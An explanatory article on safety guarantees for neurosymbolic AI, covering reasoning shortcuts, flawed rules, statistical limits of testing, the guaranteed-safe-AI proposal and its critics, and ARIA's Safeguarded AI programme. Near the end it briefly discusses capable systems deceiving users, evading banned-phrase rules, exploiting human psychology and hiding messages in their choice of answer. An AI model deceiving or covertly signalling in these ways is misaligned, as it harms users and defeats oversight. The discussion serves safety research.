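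A theorem by Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), explained in the 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues, gives two conditions under which processing images separately limits how many digits a network misreads. The same network has to read each of the k images separately, and the rule has to give a different answer for each repeated value (0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on). The share of misread digits is then at most roughly the kth root of the share of wrong answers, up to a constant factor. With two digits, a network that gets 1% of sums wrong could therefore still misread about 10% of the digits. A rule about whether two bits have an odd or even sum doesn't meet the second condition, because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 are both even, so a network could swap 0 and 1 and still get every answer right.

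Separate processing is also not enough when the training data leave out some combinations. In another experiment, Marconato and colleagues trained the systems on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. Eight pairs contained only even digits and eight only odd ones, so the networks could read even digits as odd and odd digits as even and still get every sum right. The F1 scores, out of 100, were between 85.1 and 99.3 for the sums but only between 0.1 and 0.3 for the digits, because the networks misread almost every digit.

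The same paper tested DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a collection of real driving scenes with 21 symbols and four actions.

| Training | F1 for actions | F1 for symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Labels for actions and symbols | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Symbols learned from their own labels, then passed to the rules | 64.8 | 60.3 |

The system obeyed its rules in all three cases, and the version with the lowest symbol scores chose actions best. Shortcuts don't explain all of the low symbol scores, since even the networks that learned directly from symbol labels only reached about 60. The difference of about 21 points between the first two rows better indicates what went wrong without symbol labels.

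These results show that shortcuts are common in benchmarks. According to the 2025 overview, it is hard to estimate how common they are in real applications, where developers often have no symbol labels to compare with the network's output.

### Labels and additional tasks

Labelling the symbols is the most direct remedy. If the training data contain every combination of symbols and every symbol is labelled, only the intended meaning fits. But partial labels may not be enough, as the experiment with 16 pairs of digits showed. The table gives the F1 scores for digits. The entropy term, which is added to the loss, encourages the network to use all ten digits equally often.

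| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| With digit labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| With the entropy term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| With both | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |

The combination worked well for two of the systems, but the one using semantic loss still got most digits wrong. An entropy term can also push a network in the wrong direction if some symbols are much rarer than others, as most types of road user are much rarer than cars.

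Labels also contain mistakes. In BDD-OIA, annotators marked many of the symbols that justify turning left as absent when they were present, so the networks learned to predict them as absent too. Marra and colleagues mention methods that use existing vision-language models to supply the symbols without manual labels. This costs less, but any errors in those models can carry over to the new system.

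A second task can rule out shortcuts without labels for the symbols. Suppose the driving network also trains on emergencies, in which the ambulance must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian. The "pedestrian" symbol must then be correct in all four situations. When there is a red light and no pedestrian, the ordinary rule also forces the network to output "red light". The network can still output either value for "red light" in the two situations with a pedestrian, which leaves 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities instead of 27. Three of these are still shortcuts, but they can't affect the action under either rule.

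In the 2023 experiments, this approach worked well for digits. Networks trained on sums of a few pairs of digits had F1 scores of 0 for identifying the digits, and those trained on products scored between 37.6 and 78.1. Training on both raised the scores to at least 98.3 for all three types of system. However, the developer has to find tasks that depend on the symbols in different ways. To think of training on emergencies, for example, the developer would already have to know that the difference between pedestrians and red lights matters.

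### Uncertainty estimates

If the data can't determine what a symbol means, the system could at least flag its output as uncertain. One way to detect this uncertainty is to train several networks and compare their outputs. If one labels an image "red light" and another labels it "pedestrian", the disagreement shows that the training data allow both readings. But if all the networks learn the same shortcut, their outputs agree and the comparison doesn't reveal the ambiguity.

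A single network that treats the symbols as independent can't express uncertainty between a pedestrian and a red light without increasing its loss. For an image labelled "stop", the loss reaches zero only if the network becomes certain that there is a pedestrian or certain that there is a red light. Van Krieken and colleagues identified this bias towards certainty.

A network that represents whole combinations can give "only a pedestrian" and "only a red light" a probability of 0.5 each, while still giving a probability of 1 that the car should stop. In an emergency, its output would show that the road may not be clear, so the ambulance would stop. Until someone provided labels, the ambulance would also stop at red lights when the crossing was empty.

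### Testing whether the rules allow only one meaning

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) presents a method for finding shortcuts before training. The developer lists the network's outputs, the available symbols, the rules and the intended meaning of each output. A logic solver first checks that the intended meanings satisfy the rules. It then excludes that solution and searches for another. If it finds none, the rules allow only the intended meanings.

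Suppose four outputs, n₀ to n₃, should mean 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules are that n₀ + n₃ = 3 and n₁ + n₂ = 3, and each output must have a different meaning. n₀ can take any of the four values, and each determines n₃. The remaining two digits can go to n₁ and n₂ in either order, so there are eight solutions, seven of which are shortcuts. Fixing n₁ as 1 leaves two solutions, and also fixing n₀ as 0 leaves only the intended one.

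Checking whether any two symbols can swap places isn't a sufficient test. Takemura and colleagues give the example of three outputs that should mean 0, 1 and 2. The rules require each output to be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two symbols breaks a rule, but shifting all three to 1, 2, 0 or 2, 0, 1 breaks none.

Each of the method's searches on eight benchmark tasks took about half a second or less. When each output had to have a different meaning, the rules allowed only the intended meanings in two of the eight tasks. In both driving tasks, one of them BDD-OIA, the search reached its limit of 10,000 shortcuts.

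A second program removes shortcuts by fixing the meaning of one output at a time. Fixing one or two outputs was enough for the tasks with handwritten digits. For BDD-OIA, the program had to fix all 21 outputs, so the developer rather than the rules determined what each one meant. The program failed on the other driving task, which also has 21 outputs. This is hard to reconcile with the method as described, because fixing all 21 should leave only the intended solution.

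The requirement that every output has a different meaning also makes the search miss some important shortcuts. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights gives different things the same symbol, as does one that labels every digit 0. On a task with the digits 0 to 4, the solver found no shortcuts with the requirement and two without it. A developer who keeps the requirement therefore needs another way to ensure that the network doesn't give different things the same symbol.

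Checking that a set of rules allows no shortcuts is coNP-complete in general, so no known method can do it quickly for every set of rules. Even a successful proof covers only the rules, so training may still fail to find the intended meanings, and a network that has learned them can still misclassify an image.

### When the rules are wrong

Correct symbols don't help if the rules leave something out. ROAD-R, for example, has no rule against moving both towards the car and away from it. Giunchiglia and colleagues dropped that rule because of labelling errors, since they wanted the rules to agree with the labels and the dataset to remain compatible with earlier work. A constraint layer that uses the remaining 243 rules can therefore output this contradiction and still satisfy its guarantee. Correcting the labels would have avoided the problem, and the researchers suggest that rules can help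 prevent annotation errors. They also say that their list may be incomplete and that the people who will use a system should help write its requirements.

Other rules are too strict. Marra and colleagues warn that incorrect or overly restrictive constraints can reduce performance or force outputs away from what the data show. The crossing rule could do this if a deer ran across the road. ROAD-R has no label for animals, so the most accurate description available is "crossing" without "pedestrian" or "cyclist", which is what the network predicted before enforcement. The rule forbids this description, so the system has to label the deer a pedestrian or a cyclist, or drop the "crossing" label.

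Checking the rules against the data wouldn't reveal this problem, because every labelled box in ROAD-R obeys them. But ROAD-R has only 22 videos. Even if they were a random sample of independent drives, finding no exceptions in them would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with exceptions in up to about 13% of similar drives. The data can't be used to limit the rate of exceptions on roads where animals are more common than in the videos.

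A developer could add a label for other road users and allow them to cross. The system could then describe the deer without breaking the rules, but the network would still need examples to learn what the new label means.

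## What a safety argument can rest on symbolic constraints

A safety argument is a developer's case that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. A constraint layer or checker supplies the first step, that the output satisfies the formula. Concluding that the system is safe requires six more assumptions. The table shows how each could fail for the hot water tank, where a shield forbids opening the inlet valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

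| Assumption | How it could fail | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| The rules exclude every serious harm | They prevent an overflow but allow scalding water | Review by experts and users, accident records, searches for harmful cases that the rules permit |
| The symbols match the world | The sensor reports 80 litres when the tank holds 99 | Comparison with independent measurements, or with labelled examples for images |
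| The enforcing program is correct | A programmer types 98 instead of 93 | A proof of the code, tests with forbidden commands |
| No action bypasses the check | A technician's remote control opens the valve directly | A list of everything that can move the valve, attempts to get around the check |
| The model of the environment is adequate | A pressure surge adds 3 litres in one second | Long-term measurements, safety margins, an alarm for readings outside the model |
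| A safe response exists when no output is admissible | After a restart, the tank holds 98 litres and the valve has just opened | A proof or test that the fallback, such as an overflow pipe, works from every such state |

The chance of harm is at most the sum of the chances that each assumption fails, whether or not the failures are related. Suppose that over a year the enforcing program has a one-in-a-million chance of failing and the sensor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a dangerous misreading. The bound is then just above one in a thousand, and a better proof of the program would hardly lower it.

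A second sensor would help more. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that if two redundant components fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/n, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². Two sensors that each fail one time in a thousand would both fail one time in a million. But fog can impair a camera and a laser scanner at the same time, so the developer needs evidence that the failures are independent.

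Proving programs correct is getting easier. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* describes a four-week project in which AI agents, with human review, proved security properties of the protocol behind the Signal messaging app. The proof failed on older versions with known flaws, as it should. It covered only parts of the protocol, not the whole app.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson gives an example of how little such a proof may cover. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

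### When the network has only learned to comply

Without a layer or checker, even the first step, that the output satisfies the formula, rests on statistics. Suppose a network shows no violations in 3,000 independent tests. If its true violation rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. The 95% upper bound on the violation rate is therefore about 0.1%. At that rate, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 independent decisions is

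1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The true rate may be much lower, but the tests can't establish that. Limiting the chance to 1% would require a violation rate of about one in 100,000, and showing this would take about 300,000 tests without a violation.

Both figures change if errors are related. Suppose the 3,000 test images come from 30 drives of 100 images each, and the network either obeys the rule on every image in a drive or breaks it on every one. The developer then has only 30 independent tests. The table assumes that the 1,000 later decisions come in similar groups of 100.

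| | Independent errors | Groups of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on the violation rate after 3,000 clean tests | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Chance of any violation in 1,000 decisions, at a rate of 0.1% | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of any violation in 1,000 decisions, at the upper bound | 63% | 63% |
| Average number of violations in 1,000 decisions, at the upper bound | 1 | 95 |

Grouping makes the tests less informative but also makes a violation-free run more likely at a given violation rate. Here the two effects cancel, so the final chance is 63% either way, but violations now arrive 100 at a time. A fleet of cars running the same network has this problem, because one unfamiliar road sign can cause errors in all of them.

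A shift in the inputs has no such compensating effect. If some kinds of input are up to ten times as common in use as in testing, the upper bound on the violation rate rises to 1%. At that rate, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 decisions is almost 100%.

The system can also cause the shift. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening. They say its failure rate is probably below one per million miles in the same conditions, although the 95% bound is three per million. But people may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them, and the earlier miles don't include that behavior.

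Enforcing the rule makes this calculation unnecessary for the rule, but the other assumptions still need it. If the evidence for the tank's sensor is 3,000 readings without a dangerous error, the chance of at least one such error in the next 1,000 readings could still be 63%.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that testing can ever justify high confidence in powerful AI systems. They propose "guaranteed safe AI", in which a system comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

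1. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain about them.
2. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The world model lets the rules cover outcomes, such as an overflow, as well as outputs. The tank's shield, which relies on a model of the water flow, is a small example of the approach. Dalrymple and colleagues want to apply it to far more capable systems and to uses such as driving, medical diagnosis and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The guarantee depends on verifying what the system does, so nobody has to understand the network's internal workings.

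They rank the options for each component by how much safety it would provide. Specifications range from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which would capture everything people want in every situation. Hand-written rules for limited properties, like most of the rules in ROAD-R, are at level 3. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10. Ordinary testing is at level 1 or 2, and strong guarantees start at level 8, where the developer can calculate how much of the range of possible cases remains unchecked.

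A proof guarantees safety only to the extent that the world model is accurate. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, that lower bound is only 37%. A flawless proof therefore adds little if the evidence for the world model is no stronger than 3,000 tests without an error, which support an ε of about 0.001.

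### The critics and the replies

Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to symbols, and nobody has symbolic models of the situations that matter most. He argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares the necessary biology to a thousand years of progress.

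*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, replies that a model must be a sound overapproximation, meaning that it never excludes anything that can happen, but it doesn't have to be exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will be below 50 degrees is imprecise, but it is enough to prove that a part that melts at 60 won't melt. For a virus, the reply proposes checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none can, the virus can't infect people, and this can be shown without simulating a body. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

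This answers the demand for a full simulation, but it also narrows the rule. Dickson points out that DNA can cause harm in other ways, such as being inserted directly into a cell. The check would therefore support the claim that a virus cannot infect human cells, but not the broader claim that its sequence is harmless.

A reader commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to expect overapproximations that are both sound and useful. This is the hardest point for defenders to answer in general. A traffic model in which any pedestrian may step into the road at any moment is sound, but no moving car could be proven safe in it. If the model excludes unlikely behaviour, a moving car could be proven safe, but the model may sometimes be wrong. Engineers can find limits that are both true and useful for a water tank, but nobody has shown that this can be done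 for human behaviour.

According to the same comment, monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This objection is weaker, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and monitoring tests whether it is. If the readings don't match the model, a backup controller can take over.

Dickson also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. The reply suggests cryptographic authentication, but concedes that this requires untampered hardware. Dickson expects AI to help with proofs but not with models and specifications, at least until AI systems are so advanced that the help comes too late. The Signal project fits his view so far, because its proofs were about software, which is already symbolic. The reply predicts that AI assistants will draft models and find gaps in them, with experts checking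 the results.

The two sides are closer on scope than they appear. The reply recommends the approach for power grids, supply chains and other areas where the science is well understood, but calls it unpromising for chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other safety work.

### The British research programme

The main public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of ARIA, a British government research agency. Nine teams began working on applications in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford project is about coordinating millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid. Grid operators have not adopted the learning methods that could do this, partly because the methods lack safety guarantees.

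ARIA also planned to fund one team to develop the necessary machine learning, with a budget of £18 million according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025), but it stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. ARIA (2025) explained in November that ordinary AI progress would probably supply many of the required capabilities, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable.

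The programme entered a new phase in 2026. Its new director, Ammann, sets out a revised thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a plan to turn the programme's tools into open infrastructure and a shift towards application, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics, where engineers already write exact specifications. This shift makes useful results more likely, but gives little evidence about whether the approach could work in open-ended settings.

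### Assurances in the RAIL principles

Developers also need a way to compare systems that offer different kinds of assurance. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing any AI system by its reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning. Interfacing is how well people and the system can exchange knowledge, for example through rules or explanations.

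The scale for assurances starts with networks trained without any requirements, which need external validation. The middle includes networks with relaxed rules in the loss, layers that give forbidden outputs zero probability, and checks after training. The scale ends with networks "verified by design", which have the requirements built into their structure. Chiatti and colleagues consider assurances the hardest of the four for industrial systems, which usually combine learned components with ordinary code.

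A high position on this scale doesn't establish that the requirement is right. For example, one type of network conserves energy by construction, so it would be wrong about a real pendulum, which loses energy to friction. Chiatti and colleagues acknowledge that missing physics can weaken such assurances. They also describe their scales as qualitative and say that formal definitions and metrics are still to come, so a regulator couldn't yet set a pass mark on them.

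### Conflicting rules and fallbacks

Two rules can each be right and still conflict. Suppose a car must not hit anyone and must not cross a solid line. If a pedestrian steps out and the car can avoid a collision only by crossing the line, a layer that enforces both rules has no valid output.

For autonomous vehicles, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook" that ranks the rules. If the car has to cross the line to avoid a collision, it crosses, because avoiding the collision ranks higher. In the safety argument, the developer can then no longer guarantee that the car never crosses the line, and can guarantee that it avoids a collision only when some action would avoid it. The ranking may also leave two rules unordered, and if those conflict, the developer has to decide what the car does.

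Sometimes even the highest-ranked rule can't be satisfied, or the car leaves the conditions its world model covers. Switching off a moving car's controller would be dangerous, so Dalrymple and colleagues call for a backup system with a smaller set of core rules and weaker assumptions about the environment.

The backup can also make the main controller easier to verify. The reply to critics describes a design in which the main controller only has to keep the system in states from which the backup can recover. A program predicts the next few steps and switches to the backup before the system leaves those states. Nobody has to prove that the main controller is safe over a whole journey, but the proof still has to cover the backup, the switching program and the model used to predict those steps.

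### Which harms a rule can describe

How much a rule contributes to safety depends on how close the thing a program can check is to the harm itself.

| Requirement | What the program checks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The output is valid JSON | The text itself | The values are false |
| A traffic light is not both red and green | Two labels | The network labels a red light green |
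| A robot doesn't overtighten a screw | Measured torque | The sensor or the limit is wrong |
| A laboratory machine doesn't make known pathogens | A DNA sequence against a list | The pathogen is not on the list |
| A chatbot doesn't deceive or manipulate its user | At most, substitutes such as banned phrases | A true, polite answer misleads the user |

In the first row, the rule covers the whole requirement. The screw example comes from *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* (Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari, 2026), which describes a design rather than a tested robot. A program looks up the maximum torque for the thread size and material, which is 0.6 newton metres for a small hole in aluminium. If the resistance rises too quickly, the robot stops, reverses, realigns the screw and tries again. If that fails, it calls for help.

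This design covers several of the assumptions in the safety argument. The torque limit comes from design data, a sensor measures the torque, and the robot has a response to failure. If screws repeatedly jam, the system can propose lowering the limit to 0.55, which an expert must approve. Vision is the weak point, because the rule that the screw must fit the hole depends on the robot's reading of the screw's size, and in the example the robot is only 70% confident of that reading.

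Deception has no comparable measurement. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that even "never give harmful advice" is hard to formalise, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the user's life. A rule against advice the system believes is harmful would require a reliable way to read the network's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A developer can ban a list of phrases instead, but a capable system that pursues a goal may find harmful answers that contain none of them.

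Dickson adds that a genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context, so a rule requiring every statement to be true would not be enough. Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting human psychology.

The reply's partial defence is to limit how much the system can communicate. If a task has exactly one admissible answer, as a proper Sudoku does, the system can only give that answer or decline. That choice conveys at most one bit, which leaves almost no room for a hidden message. With 1,023 admissible answers and the option to decline, the choice could convey ten bits. Ordinary advice can take far more forms than that, so the defence works best for tasks with few admissible answers, which are also the tasks that least need a chatbot.

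### When a soft rule is the better choice

A rule with exceptions can do more harm when enforced than when broken. Let a be the share of inputs for which the network's output breaks the rule but is correct, and b the share for which it breaks the rule and is wrong. If enforcement costs L each time it replaces a correct output and prevents a loss of H each time it replaces a wrong one, it is worthwhile when

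b × H > a × L

Suppose a is 1% and b is 0.1%. Enforcement is then worthwhile only if a wrong output does more than ten times as much harm as a blocked correct one. For a rule without exceptions, such as that a patient's ten-year risk can't be below their five-year risk, a is zero. Enforcement then prevents harm without blocking any correct outputs, so it only has to be worth the computing time.

The formula assumes that the replacement for a wrong output is harmless. If the system has no safe fallback, or the network often misreads the symbols, H may be small or negative. A soft rule also suits preferences, such as a smooth ride, that should give way to other goals, and facts that help a network learn from few examples. Marra and colleagues similarly describe the choice as one of what knowledge to encode, how strongly to enforce it and under which assumptions.

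A developer who is unsure about a rule can also penalize violations of it during training and have a checker flag violations for a person to review, without replacing the output. The network can then still make exceptions to the rule, and experts can use the record of flagged cases to revise the rule. This works only if a person has time to respond, so it wouldn't work for a car approaching a pedestrian at 50 kilometres an hour.
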